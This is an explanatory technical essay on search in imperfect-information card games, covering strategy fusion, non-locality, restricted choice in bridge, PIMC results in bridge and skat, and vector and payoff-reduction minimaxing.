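An outcome vector lists the result of one strategy in each world, for example 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. With five worlds, the vector 11100 describes a strategy that wins in worlds 1, 2 and 3 and loses in worlds 4 and 5. If the worlds are equally likely, the strategy wins 3/5 of the time.

A plan's average result isn't enough to value a position when the opponent knows which world is the real one. Suppose Min has two moves, and Max's plan produces 11100 after one and 00111 after the other (each digit is a world, and 1 is a win for Max). Min can choose a different move in each world, so Max wins only in worlds where the plan wins after both moves. Taking the smaller digit in each place gives 00100, an average of 1/5. A search that kept only the averages would value the position at 3/5, because the plan averages 3/5 after either move.

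### Five worlds and four values

These vectors come from the five-world game that Li and colleagues use to compare pure and mixed strategies, which also shows how non-locality works. The worlds are equally likely, and Min knows which one is true and plays *a* or *b*. Max sees Min's move but not the world, and then makes the last move of the game:

| Min's move | Max's move | Outcome vector | Average |
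|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | *l* | 11100 | 3/5 |
| *a* | *r* | 00011 | 2/5 |
| *b* | *L* | 11000 | 2/5 |
| *b* | *R* | 00111 | 3/5 |

If Max can see which world is the actual one, Max always has a winning move. After *a*, Max plays *l* in the first three worlds and *r* in the other two, and after *b*, Max plays *L* in the first two and *R* in the other three. The clairvoyant value is therefore 1.

Requiring Max to choose one move after *a* and one after *b*, the same in every world, removes strategy fusion. By the averages in the table, *l* is better than *r* after *a*, and *R* is better than *L* after *b*. But Max wins with *l* and *R* only in world 3, because Min plays *b* in worlds 1 and 2, where *R* loses, and *a* in worlds 4 and 5, where *l* loses. This pair of locally best moves therefore guarantees only 1/5.

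Max has four pure strategies, and their guarantees are easy to work out by taking the smaller entry in each world:

| | *L* after *b* | *R* after *b* |
|---|---|---|
| ***l* after *a*** | 11000, or 2/5 | 00100, or 1/5 |
| ***r* after *a*** | 00000, or 0 | 00011, or 2/5 |

The best pure strategies guarantee 2/5, and each includes one move that looks inferior at the position where Max makes it. The table also shows why no search of the position after *a* can settle Max's choice there. The right move is *l* if Max would play *L* after *b*, and *r* if Max would play *R*, but the game can't reach the position after *b* once Min has played *a*.

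PIMC makes both errors in this game. Before Min moves, it values the game at 1. On Max's turn, it compares the averages over all five worlds and plays *l* or *R*, so it guarantees only 1/5. Strategy fusion accounts for the difference between 1 and 2/5, and non-locality for the difference between 2/5 and 1/5.

Max can do better still by tossing a coin to choose a reply to either of Min's moves. In every world, exactly one of *l* and *r* wins, and exactly one of *L* and *R* wins. Max therefore wins half the time whatever Min does.

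No strategy guarantees Max more than 1/2. Min can play *a* with probability 3/8 in worlds 1 and 2, 1/2 in world 3, and 5/8 in worlds 4 and 5. Whether Min plays *a* or *b*, Max's two moves then win equally often, so Max averages 1/2 with any strategy.

Randomising isn't always practical, however. In *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games*, Li, Zanuttini and Ventos (2025) point out that pure strategies are easier to interpret and check, and suit teaching human players, who tend to reason with them.

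### Why the position after *a* has different odds

Before Min moves, each world has a probability of 1/5. After Min plays *a*, the probabilities depend on how likely Min was to play *a* in each world. If $p(w)$ is the original probability of world $w$ and $q(w)$ is the probability that Min plays *a* in it, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(w \mid a) = \frac{p(w)\,q(w)}{\sum_{v} p(v)\,q(v)}.$$

The averages of 3/5 and 2/5 assume that $q(w)$ is the same in every world, but a Min who knows the world has no reason to play that way. Against *l* and *R*, Min plays *a* in worlds 4 and 5 but never in worlds 1 and 2. If Min also plays *a* in world 3, where both moves lose for Min, then *l* wins only one time in three when Max gets to play it.

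Max can't correct the odds just by working out Min's best play, because Min's best play depends on Max's. If Max switches from *l* to *r* in response to the new odds, Min switches from *a* to *b* in the worlds where *r* wins if *b* is better for Min. Even with the odds from Min's equilibrium strategy, a program could still choose *l* and *R* every time, because Max's moves tie at both positions. If Min noticed, it could again hold the program to 1/5.

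The connection between the two positions is clearer in a formula. Let $x_a(w)$ and $x_b(w)$ be Max's results in world $w$ after *a* and after *b*. What Max can guarantee with a pure strategy is

$$\sum_w p(w)\,\min\{x_a(w),\,x_b(w)\}.$$

A win after *a* adds nothing in a world where Max loses after *b*. Max therefore needs moves after *a* and *b* that win in the same worlds, even if other moves win in more worlds. According to Li and colleagues, this dependence between distant positions is also why finding the best pure strategy is NP-hard.

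### A wrong choice earlier in the game

Non-locality affects Max's last move in the five-world game, but it can also make a search misjudge a move near the start. Cazenave and Ventos illustrate this with three equally likely worlds. Max first chooses between a move that loses in every world and a move that lets Min, who knows the world, continue to position *D* or *E*. Max can then choose 100 or 011 at *D*, and 100 or 000 at *E*.

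A search that chooses the best average at each position takes 011 at *D* and 100 at *E*. These moves have no winning world in common, so the search values the first move at 0, the same as the move that always loses. But if Max plans to take 100 at *D* as well, Max wins in world 1 wherever Min goes, so the first move is worth 1/3. Winning in worlds 2 and 3 at *D* doesn't help, because Min will go to *E* in those worlds and Max will lose.

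### A missing jack

The problem arises in a well-known bridge situation. Dummy (North) holds the king, 10, 9, 8 and 7 of hearts, and declarer (South) holds the ace, 6, 5 and 4. The defenders have the queen, jack, 3 and 2. South leads the ace, West plays the 2, and East plays the queen. South then leads the 4, and West plays the 3.

Only the jack is still missing. If East has it, declarer should capture it with dummy's king. If West has it, declarer should play the 10, which wins the trick, and capture the jack with the king later. The wrong choice loses a trick.

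With no other information about the hands, deals where East began with both the queen and jack outnumber deals where East began with the queen alone by 12 to 11. A program that gives equal weight to every deal consistent with the cards played will therefore play the king.

But an East who held both the queen and jack could have played the jack on the first round. If East chooses between them at random, only half of those deals lead to the present position, so the odds become 11 to 6 in favour of the 10, which wins about 65% of the time. Double dummy analysis gives no reason to make this adjustment, because the queen and jack are equivalent when East holds both, and playing either is never a mistake.

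Declarer can also choose well without knowing East's habits, by planning for both cards that East might play on the first round. Of all possible deals, East has the queen alone in 6.2%, the jack alone in another 6.2%, and both in 6.8%. The plans compare as follows:

| Declarer's plan for the second round | Guaranteed share of all deals |
|---|---|
| Play the 10 after either card | 12.4% |
| Play the king after either card | 6.8% |
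| Play the king after one card and the 10 after the other | 6.2% |

The last plan does badly because, when East has both cards, East can play whichever one leads declarer to play the 10. Bridge players call the reasoning behind the first plan the principle of restricted choice. It relies on comparing what East could have done in different deals, and a search that starts from the second round leaves out that comparison.

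### When the player knows the opponent's strategy

Non-locality disappears if Max knows exactly how Min will play. Li and colleagues return to the five-world game and suppose that Min plays *a* in worlds 1 and 2, plays *b* in worlds 4 and 5, and tosses a coin in world 3. Max can now calculate a belief for each position by multiplying the original probability of each world by the probability that Min's moves lead there:

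| Position | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 | World 5 | Max's best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After *a* | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/10 | 0 | 0 | *l* |
| After *b* | 0 | 0 | 1/10 | 1/5 | 1/5 | *R* |

The numbers in each row add up to 1/2, the probability that the game reaches that position. After *a*, *l* wins in every world that is still possible, so *l* contributes 1/2 to Max's average and *r* contributes nothing. After *b*, *R* contributes the other 1/2, so Max wins every time with the same pair of moves that guarantees only 1/5 against an unknown opponent.

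Once $q(w)$ is fixed, Max's average is

$$\sum_w p(w)\,q(w)\,x_a(w) + \sum_w p(w)\,\bigl(1-q(w)\bigr)\,x_b(w).$$

The choice after *a* affects only the first sum, and the choice after *b* affects only the second, so Max can maximise each separately. In larger trees, a search adds the values of the positions Min might move to, whereas ordinary minimax takes the smallest. Li and colleagues show that the work grows only in proportion to the size of the tree times the number of worlds.

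Of course, Max's prediction could be wrong. Li and colleagues let Min follow the predicted strategy with probability $1-e$ and otherwise play in whatever way is worst for Max. Choosing *l* and *R* then averages

$$(1-e) + \frac{e}{5} = 1 - \frac{4e}{5},$$

while tossing a coin after each move averages 1/2. Max should rely on the prediction as long as $e$ is below 5/8. Even a prediction that fails 60% of the time is worth using here, because it gains so much when it's right. If Max can use only pure strategies, the limit rises to 5/7, since the safer alternatives guarantee less than the coin does.

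### What an opponent can learn from a win not taken

Long and colleagues illustrate non-locality with a different game, where Max knows the world and Min doesn't. There are two worlds, which we can take to be equally likely. Max either goes right and ends the game, or goes left and lets Min choose between two replies, *c* and *d*. A win for Max scores +1 and a loss scores −1:

| Max's move | Min's reply | World 1 | World 2 |
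|---|---|---|---|
| Right | none | +1 | −1 |
| Left | *c* | −1 | +1 |
| Left | *d* | +1 | −1 |

In world 1, Max can win at once by going right, so if Max goes left, Min can infer that they are in world 2 and reply with *d*. PIMC doesn't make this inference. It samples both worlds, finds that each reply wins for Min in one of them, and chooses at random. Against a Max who always takes the immediate win, Min scores half a point less per game on average because of this mistake.

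Max can't exploit the inference by going left in world 1 as a bluff, because *d* gives Max the same +1 as going right. Min would have a better reply than *d* only if Max bluffed often. For example, if world 1 had a probability of 3/4 and Max always went left, *c* would beat Max three times in four.

Declarers make similar inferences in bridge. Cazenave and Ventos describe a deal from the bridge expert Fred Gitelman in which declarer needs 12 tricks and so can lose only one. West takes the first trick with the ace of diamonds, then leads a small club. If West held the queen of clubs, winning one trick with it would defeat the contract, so West would be unlikely to risk that trick by leading the suit. Declarer can infer that West doesn't have the queen and decide not to finesse against it. According to Cazenave and Ventos, GIB doesn't make this inference and takes the finesse.

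In this deal, as in the two games, a player with private information chooses where the play goes, and a search that starts from the resulting position uses the wrong odds. The two games differ in how easily the other player can correct those odds. In Long and colleagues' game, Min only has to consider the certain win that Max turned down. In the five-world game, whether Min prefers *a* or *b* depends on what Max would do after each, so Max has to choose both replies together.

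Weighting the sampled worlds, as GIB does, can therefore help with the first kind of problem. Accurate weights would lead Min to *d*. But the weights reflect only moves already made, so if PIMC then solves each world with everything visible, it still ignores what the players could infer from later moves.

### Different uses of the term

Long and colleagues define non-locality as a property of the game, in which a position's value may depend on parts of the game tree outside its subtree. Cazenave and Ventos use the word for the resulting mistake of choosing moves that are locally optimal but globally inferior. A game can have the property without a search making the mistake, since a search limited to the subtree may still happen to choose the right move.

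Researchers studying equilibrium play use the idea more broadly. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) connects non-locality with the requirement that searching one part of a game produce a strategy consistent with an optimal strategy for the whole game. Meeting this requirement is the central difficulty in subgame solving, where a program recalculates its strategy for part of a game during play.

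*Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) describes a related concept, local consistency, as similar in spirit to non-locality. A program may follow one equilibrium in one part of a game and a different equilibrium in another part, and the combination may not be an equilibrium. The best pure strategies in the five-world game have the same problem. Playing *l* and *L* guarantees 2/5, and so does playing *r* and *R*, but playing *l* and *R* guarantees only 1/5, and playing *r* and *L* guarantees nothing.

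## How much do these errors cost in actual games?

In the second edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig called PIMC "averaging over clairvoyancy" and wrote that it recommends something "no sane person would follow". Smaill's lecture slides based on the textbook, *Fundamentals of Artificial Intelligence* (2008), give an example with two roads. Road A leads to a small heap of gold. Road B leads to a fork, where one branch has a mound of jewels and on the other a bus will run you over. If you know which branch has the jewels, you should take road B. PIMC gives the same advice to a traveller who doesn't know. This is the same mistake as in the two-world tree, but the possible loss is greater.

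But programs that use PIMC have played bridge and skat at the level of human experts. Long and colleagues accept that the criticism of PIMC is technically correct but say it does not explain this success. If the method were fundamentally wrong, no program using it should come close to human strength.

### GIB's results

Ginsberg tested his program, GIB, on Bridge Master, a commercial set of 180 problems in declarer play, with 36 at each of five levels. If declarer chooses an inferior line, Bridge Master rearranges the defenders' cards where necessary to make the contract fail, so a wrong play can't succeed by luck. GIB had 90 seconds per problem and sampled at most 50 deals for each decision. It solved 100 problems, while Bridge Baron, another commercial program, solved 33.

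Ginsberg later ran the same problems with a corrected search, which looks for a single plan that works in as many of the sampled deals as possible:

| Level | GIB with PIMC | GIB with the corrected search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 36 |
| 2 | 23 | 34 |
| 3 | 12 | 34 |
| 4 | 21 | 31 |
| 5 | 13 | 28 |
| Total | 100 | 163 |

PIMC does worst at level 3. Ginsberg attributes this to the problems increasingly requiring declarer to combine several chances, as line D did in his queen-of-spades example. The hardest levels depend more on complicated endings, which a double dummy solver is good at finding. The corrected search solves 63 of the 80 problems that PIMC failed.

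But experts composed these problems to have one right answer. In long matches between the two versions of GIB, the corrected search gained only about 0.1 International Match Points (IMPs) per deal. IMPs are the usual scale for comparing two results on the same deal, and Ginsberg puts the gap between an average club player and an expert at about 1.5 per deal. He considers 0.1 significant for a program that already played so well, but warns that the measurement is noisy. Results on a single deal have a standard deviation of about 5.5 IMPs, so an advantage of 0.1 would take about 12,000 deals to reach two standard errors. The figure covers only declarer play, since both versions defend with PIMC.

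At the 1998 world championships, GIB competed against some of the best card players on twelve problems harder than Bridge Master's. It led at the halfway point and finished twelfth of 34. It sampled 500 deals per decision and took about ten minutes per problem, while the humans had 90. Ginsberg had found beforehand that more time helped little or not at all, as we would expect if the remaining mistakes came from strategy fusion rather than sampling noise.

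"Expert level" applies to GIB's card play more than to its whole game. Early versions ranked about average on OKBridge, an internet bridge club, after thousands of deals, and Ginsberg considered bidding the program's weakest area.

### The cost in skat

Skat uses 32 cards. One player, the soloist, plays against the other two. Each player holds ten cards, and the remaining two cards are set aside. Long's program Kermit uses PIMC to choose which card to play. It also has a bidding module trained on human games and a component that infers hidden cards.

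Long compared Kermit with two members of the Canadian team that won the world championships in 2006 and 2008. Kermit averaged 836 points to Eric Luz's 739 over about 2,300 hands, and 876 to Ron Link's 898 over 408 hands. Neither difference is large enough to rule out luck. By June 2011, Kermit had played more than 354,000 games on a public server, and Long saw no sign that its human opponents had learned to exploit it.

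Long and colleagues compared PIMC with a near-optimal player, because the people it beats may also play badly. They used skat endings with three tricks left, which are small enough to solve. About 15% of games are still undecided at that point. They solved 3,000 of these undecided endings with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), an algorithm that approaches an equilibrium by repeatedly adjusting each player's strategy. PIMC lost 0.42 tournament points per ending against this solution.

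Averaged over all deals, including those already decided, the loss is $0.15 \times 0.42 = 0.063$ points, or about 11 points over a tournament of 180 deals. Luck and other differences give tournament scores a standard deviation of 778 points, so the loss would be almost impossible to notice in one tournament.

The comparison has two weaknesses. CFR is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium with three players, although Long and colleagues say it often seems to in small games. The test also leaves out the first seven tricks, when many more cards are hidden. Long calculates that if PIMC lost 0.42 points on every full deal, it would lose 15 points over the usual list of 36 deals, on which Kermit averages 937. He calls this extrapolation "a big assumption".

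These errors do much more damage in some positions. Long describes a soloist who holds the ace of diamonds and the tens of clubs and spades, must discard one card, and needs to win both remaining tricks. There are no trumps, and only an ace beats a ten. One opponent holds the aces of clubs and spades. The soloist should discard a ten and lead the ace of diamonds. That opponent must then throw one of the two aces without knowing which ten is left, so the soloist wins both tricks half the time.

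In every determinization, the opponent sees the remaining ten and keeps the right ace. PIMC therefore scores every lead as a loss and is as likely to lead the ten, which loses at once, as the right card. This cuts its chance of winning from 50% to 25%. Kermit breaks such ties by maximising the card points it collects, which works here, but Long shows another position where the same rule makes the soloist discard the only card that could win.

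### Which games suit PIMC?

Long and colleagues wanted to predict how much these errors would hurt play in a game too big to solve. Strategy fusion and non-locality are hard to detect in such a game, so the researchers chose three properties that are easier to measure and should affect how often PIMC goes wrong.

*Leaf correlation* is the probability that all the choices at the last move lead to the same result. *Bias* is the probability that such a settled position is a win for a particular player. The *disambiguation factor* measures how quickly a player's information sets shrink as the game goes on.

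The tests of these properties used artificial games of eight moves, with two choices at each move. Each player first receives one of eight private facts at random, so there are 64 possible worlds, and both players see every move. With a leaf correlation of 0.5 and a bias of 0.75, the last choice decides the result in half of the final pairs, the first player wins either way in three-eighths, and the first player loses either way in one-eighth. A disambiguation factor of 0.3 means that each information set has a 30% chance of splitting in half whenever its player is to move, and each half may split again by the same rule. At a factor of 0, the player never learns anything directly about the opponent's private fact, and at 1, the player can see the whole game from the first move.

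The researchers generated 10,000 trees for each combination of settings. On each tree, PIMC played two games, one from each side, against an equilibrium strategy computed with CFR. A player choosing moves at random took the same test. A win scored +1 and a loss −1. In the settings that Long plots, PIMC lost at most about 0.2 points per game, which means winning 40% of games instead of 50%. The random player lost up to about 0.9.

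Low leaf correlation hurt PIMC most. When the last move usually matters, a search that assumes all hidden information is known can nearly always find a win later, so it treats the early moves as unimportant. The same error occurs in Ginsberg's example, where the search postpones a guess, but here it affects the whole game. Bias had a small effect, and PIMC did somewhat better in lopsided games.

PIMC lost the most at middling values of the disambiguation factor and did better at both ends. When the factor is near 1, the game is almost fully visible, so PIMC's assumption is nearly true. When it is near 0, there is so much luck that even an optimal player can't gain much, and the random player does fairly well too. PIMC's advantage over random play therefore grows as players learn more.

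To measure the same properties in real games, the researchers played random cards from the start of 10,000 human-bid games for each of the three main types of skat contract, and sampled positions near the end. They did the same with 3,000 games of hearts, another trick-taking game. Leaf correlation was between 0.8 and nearly 1 in both games, since the result is usually settled before the last trick. Disambiguation was about 0.6, since each card played rules out many deals. In artificial games with similar values, PIMC lost about 0.1 points per game to the equilibrium player and did 0.4 points better than random play.

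This fits the strong results in skat, but the prediction is rough. A game of eight binary moves is very different from one with ten tricks and three players, and random play may reach one-sided endings more often than good play does.

### An opponent who adapts

Poker is at the other end of the scale, because the betting doesn't directly reveal any cards. Long and colleagues used Kuhn poker, a miniature version with three cards, say a king, a queen and a jack. Two players each put in one chip and get one card. The first player checks or bets another chip, and the second can bet after a check. A player facing a bet calls or folds, and the higher card wins unless someone folds. The game's disambiguation factor is 0, and its leaf correlation and bias are both 0.5.

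The researchers measured average winnings against an equilibrium player and against a best response, meaning an opponent who knows the strategy and plays as well as possible against it:

| Player | Against equilibrium | Against a best response |
|---|---|---|
| PIMC, moving first | −0.056 | −0.083 |
| PIMC, moving second | +0.056 | −0.166 |
| Random, moving first | −0.161 | −0.417 |
| Random, moving second | −0.130 | −0.500 |

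Against an equilibrium opponent, PIMC does as well as equilibrium play, which loses 0.056 chips per game moving first and wins 0.056 moving second. Against an opponent that knows its strategy, PIMC does worse than equilibrium play by 0.222 chips per game when it moves second. This difference is called its exploitability.

We can trace this loss by hand. Suppose PIMC moves second, holds the queen and faces a bet. It treats the king and jack as equally likely, so calling averages 0 and folding loses 1, and it always calls. With the jack it never bluffs, because in every determinization the opponent sees the jack and calls. An opponent who knows all this bets only with the king, winning 2 chips from the queen and 1 from the jack. The opponent's queen breaks even and the jack loses 1, so the opponent averages

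$$\frac{1.5 + 0 - 1}{3} = \frac{1}{6},$$

which matches PIMC's loss in the table. The automatic call comes from non-locality, since PIMC ignores what the bet implies about the opponent's card. The missing bluff comes from letting the opponent see a hidden card.

Long and colleagues acknowledge that PIMC might do substantially worse against a player who sets out to exploit it. The artificial games couldn't test this, because the opponent always played an equilibrium strategy. The researchers also note that their real games lie at the extremes of the three properties, so they didn't test any in between.

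### Legends of Code and Magic

A September 2026 study applied the same ideas to Legends of Code and Magic, a two-player card game designed for AI research. Each player drafts a 30-card deck from a pool that changes every game, then battles to reduce the opponent's health to zero. At the start of the battle, there are about $2^{101}$ possibilities for the hidden cards. Haluška and Schmid (2024) had written in *Learning to Beat ByteRL* that state spaces of this size make current search methods unusable. The game's champion, ByteRL, is a neural network that plays without searching.

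*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* describes a program that samples the hidden cards instead of listing them all. Its network learned by imitating the runner-up in the 2022 competition. On each turn the program does the following:

1. It generates candidate plans for the whole turn.
2. It samples up to 384 worlds, using the runner-up's drafting habits to guess the opponent's deck.
3. It plays each plan in each world, simulates one turn by the opponent, and has the network estimate the chance of winning.
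4. It chooses the plan with the best average.

ByteRL drafted identical decks for both sides, so the test covered only the battle. Under the official time limit, the program won 51.35% of 10,000 games, a number fixed in advance (95% confidence interval: 50.37% to 52.33%). The same network won 26.8% without search, so search added almost 25 percentage points.

The study attributes this success to the three properties from Long and colleagues, but the comparison is loose. Long and colleagues measure leaf correlation by comparing different final moves in the same world, which shows how much the last decision matters. The study instead samples two worlds and checks whether the same player wins in both, which shows how much the hidden cards matter. The study also counts a bias close to 0.5 in PIMC's favour, although PIMC did slightly better in the artificial games when bias was extreme.

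The design also leaves little opportunity for strategy fusion. The program uses the same plan in every sampled world and makes no further choices inside the search, and its network receives only the cards of the player whose position it evaluates. The result is good evidence that sampling works with a huge number of worlds, but weaker evidence that a search that lets the player use hidden information would play well.

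The study also tested exploitability. Haluška and Schmid had trained an attacker by having a network copy ByteRL's moves from 110,000 games, then improving it through practice against ByteRL itself. The 2026 study repeated this attack and then trained attackers against two versions of its own program, with a fixed pool of 32 decks:

| Defender | Attacker's final win rate | Attacker's peak |
|---|---|---|
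| ByteRL, no search | 90.1% | 97.0% |
| Search with 16 worlds | 61.9% | 65.0% |
| Search with 64 worlds | 69.3% | 74.5% |

Search made the program much harder for a trained attacker to beat, even though it was only about as strong as ByteRL in direct play. The attackers still won well over half their games, and a better attack might win more. Each defender faced only one trained attacker, which is too few to conclude that 64 worlds are worse than 16. The study also didn't test attacks on the stronger version that played the 10,000 games.

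Sampling hidden cards doesn't always work this well. In *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* (2026), a fair determinized search won 26% of games against an expert opponent, while a search that could see the hidden cards won 85%.

### More worlds or deeper search?

A program with limited time must divide it between sampling worlds and searching each one. In Legends of Code and Magic, sampling more than 32 worlds brought no further gain, and neither did looking further ahead, but considering more candidate plans kept helping.

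Kowalski, Ciężkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Resource Allocation for Ensemble Determinization MCTS*, measured this trade-off directly. Their program builds a separate search tree for each sampled world, including the order of future cards, and plays the move with the most visits across all the trees. It had 250,000 simulations per turn, divided equally among the trees. The opponent had the same budget but used a single tree and sampled the hidden cards afresh for each simulation. The table gives the program's score in percent over 2,000 games per entry, with a margin of error of about 2 points:

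| Trees | Simulations per tree | Jaipur | Lost Cities | Splendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250,000 | 40.6 | 40.9 | 52.0 |
| 2 | 125,000 | 47.1 | 47.9 | 63.7 |
| 5 | 50,000 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 64.4 |
| 10 | 25,000 | 53.4 | 50.2 | 59.8 |
| 25 | 10,000 | 46.9 | 44.0 | 52.3 |

Jaipur, Lost Cities and Splendor are commercial tabletop games. Jaipur and Lost Cities hide the players' hands, while in Splendor almost everything is visible except the order of the cards still to come. Between five and ten trees worked best in Jaipur and Lost Cities, and between two and five in Splendor. With only one tree, the program treats a single guess at the hidden cards as the truth, while with 25 it searches each guess too shallowly.

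Kowalski and colleagues also let the program adjust the number of trees during the game, adding one after close decisions and removing one after clear ones. The best settings gained 3.3 points in Jaipur and 5.1 in Splendor, while most settings made play worse in Lost Cities. But each gain is the best of 21 settings, and with 1,000 games per setting, the margin of error on the difference is nearly 4 points.

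Giving more simulations to the trees where the best move was still unclear often made the program play worse. In Jaipur, three ways of doing this lost between 8 and 16.5 points when the program added up visits across trees, because the undecided trees then had more influence on the final choice. The losses largely disappeared when each tree had one vote.

The results also depended on whether the researchers limited the search by number of simulations or by time. In Splendor, two adaptive versions scored about 2 points higher than the fixed version with 250,000 simulations per move, but 6 to 8 points lower when each program had one second per move.

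## How can a search be made to play the same move in every world?

PIMC commits to a single card for the current turn, but it lets the solver pick a different card in each world on Max's later turns. *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games* (Frank, Basin and Matsubara, 1998) introduced two searches, vector minimaxing and payoff-reduction minimaxing, that commit to a single card on each of Max's turns. Both assume best defence, so Min sees the true world and Max doesn't.

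### Vector minimaxing

Like ordinary minimax, vector minimaxing works backwards from the end of the game, but it gives each position an outcome vector instead of a single number:

1. At the end of the game, it records Max's result in each world.
2. Where Min is to move, it takes the lowest result in each world separately, because Min knows the world and can choose a different move in each.
3. Where Max is to move, it averages each move's vector, weighting the worlds by their probabilities. It chooses the move with the highest average and keeps that move's whole vector.

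Let $v_w(n)$ be the entry for world $w$ at position $n$. When Max is to move, the search sets

$$v_w(n) = v_w(m^*) \text{ for every } w, \quad \text{where } m^* = \arg\max_m \sum_w p(w)\,v_w(m)$$

and $m$ runs over the positions one move away. A double dummy solver uses $v_w(n) = \max_m v_w(m)$ instead, so it can take each world's result from a different move.

In the two-world tree, PIMC combines the wins of *a* and *b*, but vector minimaxing must keep the vector of one or the other. Each vector averages 0, so vector minimaxing takes the right branch and wins.

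Vector minimaxing always finds a plan that wins in every world if one exists. We can show this by working backwards from the end of the game. If Max is to move and has such a plan, at least one move leads to a vector of all 1s, which has the highest possible average, so the search chooses a vector of all 1s. If Min is to move, every reply leads to a vector of all 1s, so the lowest result in each world is also 1. In Ginsberg's queen-of-spades example, the search therefore chooses line D, which PIMC can't distinguish from a line that leaves declarer with a guess.

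### When no plan wins everywhere

If every plan loses somewhere, Max has to decide which worlds to give up, and vector minimaxing makes this decision separately at each position. It goes wrong in the three-world tree from Cazenave and Ventos, where Max can lose at once or let Min continue to *D* or *E*:

| Position | Vectors available | Vector kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| *D*, Max to move | 100 or 011 | 011 | 2/3 |
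| *E*, Max to move | 100 or 000 | 100 | 1/3 |
| Min to move | 011 at *D*, 100 at *E* | 000 | 0 |
| Start, Max to move | 000 or 000 | 000 | 0 |

The search therefore can't tell the losing move from the one that is worth 1/3.

PIMC chooses the right opening move here. With everything visible, Max wins at *D* in every world and at *E* only in world 1, so PIMC gives Min's position the vector 100 and a value of 1/3. PIMC makes its mistake later, if the game reaches *D* and it takes 011. Removing strategy fusion can therefore make an individual decision worse.

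Vector minimaxing gives a lower bound on what Max's best pure strategy guarantees, because its value comes from a plan that Max could actually follow. PIMC gives an upper bound, so when the two searches agree, their common value must be correct. In the five-world game from the section on non-locality, the best pure strategy guarantees 2/5, while vector minimaxing gives 1/5 and PIMC gives 1.

### Lowering payoffs that Min would never allow

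In the three-world tree, Max's wins at *D* in worlds 2 and 3 are worthless, because Min will go to *E* instead. Payoff-reduction minimaxing removes such wins before Max chooses:

1. It solves each world with everything visible and records the value of each position where Min is to move.
2. It goes through the results at the end of the game. If a result in some world is higher than the value of any Min position on the way there, it lowers the result to that value.
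3. It runs vector minimaxing on the lowered results.

With everything visible, Min's position in the three-world tree has the vector 100. The search therefore turns every win in worlds 2 and 3 beneath it into a loss:

| Position | Original vectors | Lowered vectors | Max's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *D* | 100 or 011 | 100 or 000 | 100 |
| *E* | 100 or 000 | 100 or 000 | 100 |

Vector minimaxing now takes 100 at both positions. Min's position gets a value of 1/3, so Max chooses the right opening move and also plays correctly at *D*.

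Lowering the results never changes what a plan guarantees. Suppose that when everything is visible, Min can hold Max to a value $V$ from some position in world $w$. Min can do this whatever plan Max follows, so a plan that lets Min reach the position already guarantees at most $V$ in that world. Capping the results beneath the position at $V$ therefore affects only the averages that vector minimaxing compares.

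Payoff reduction fails in the five-world game. With everything visible, Min's position has the vector 11111, so the search lowers no payoffs and still chooses *l* and *R*, which guarantee only 1/5. Payoff reduction removes wins that Min could prevent even if Max saw everything, but in this game Max loses only because the world is hidden.

The search would play better if Min had another option. Suppose Min could also end the game at once with the vector 11000. The visible value of Min's position would then be 11000, and the search would lower *l* and *L* to 11000 and *r* and *R* to 00000. It would choose *l* and *L* and guarantee 2/5. The best pure strategy guarantees 2/5 with or without this option, so the extra move helps only the heuristic.

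The missing jack of hearts is a bridge example of the same failure. Declarer can always take every trick if the cards are visible, so the search has nothing to lower. Whether East plays the queen or the jack, the search compares 6.8% for the king with 6.2% for the 10 and plays the king. It therefore misses the plan of always playing the 10, which works almost twice as often as always playing the king.

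### Tests on bridge problems

Frank, Basin and Matsubara tested the searches on simple game trees and on a large database of bridge problems that they generated from an expert text. Both new searches beat Monte Carlo sampling. Sampling solved 66% of the bridge problems, while payoff-reduction minimaxing solved over 95% and was accurate enough that they found five errors in the expert text.

Vector minimaxing helped much less. *The State of Automated Bridge Play* (Bethe, 2010), a review of the field, describes its improvement over sampling as small. Vector minimaxing removes strategy fusion, and payoff reduction adds a partial remedy for non-locality. The difference in their results doesn't show that non-locality caused most of sampling's failures, because vector minimaxing can also make mistakes that sampling avoids, as it does with the opening move in the three-world tree. Its small net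 gain may therefore understate the harm done by strategy fusion.

A program called Finesse did even better by using knowledge of bridge. Frank, Basin and Bundy (2000), in *Combining Knowledge and Search to Solve Single-Suit Bridge*, tested it on problems about playing the cards of one suit. Finesse searches only recognised bridge tactics, so it can identify the best strategy quickly. It found an optimal solution to every problem and produced an English explanation of each. Its results also showed that 3% of the expert answers were wrong.

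Speed was the main obstacle to using these searches in a complete bridge program. According to Bethe, vector minimaxing was unreasonably slow for what it gained, and payoff reduction was too slow to use. Adding another technique, beta reduction, solved many more problems but made the search ten times slower. Alpha-beta pruning works well with numbers because any two can be ranked, but one vector can be better than another in some worlds and worse in others, so a search that compares vectors has fewer chances to skip part of the tree. Bethe thought Ginsberg's modifications to GIB gave better results in practice.

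### Why finding the best plan is hard

Finding the best pure strategy is NP-hard, even if Min sees everything. No known method can do it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the tree, and such a method would also give polynomial-time solutions to a large class of other problems for which nobody has found one. Li and colleagues note that Frank and Basin proved the problem NP-hard using another problem called Clique.

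The Clique problem is to find the largest set of people in a group who all know each other. We can turn it into a game with one world for each person, all equally likely, where Min knows which world is true. Min names two people who don't know each other, and Max has to give up one of them. Max loses if the true world is that person's and wins otherwise.

Max plans which person to give up from each pair of strangers. If Max ever gives up a person, Min can win in that person's world by naming that pair. The worlds where Max is sure to win therefore never include those of two strangers. Conversely, Max can save any set of people who all know each other, because each pair of strangers includes at most one of them. The best plan therefore saves the largest such set, and finding it solves Clique.

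Suppose three people all know each other and a fourth knows nobody. Max should always give up the fourth person, which guarantees a win in three worlds out of four. But each of Max's choices loses in exactly one world, so vector minimaxing gives them all the same average. If it breaks the ties badly, Max could save only the fourth person. Payoff reduction doesn't help, because a Max who could see the true world would always give up the other person and win.

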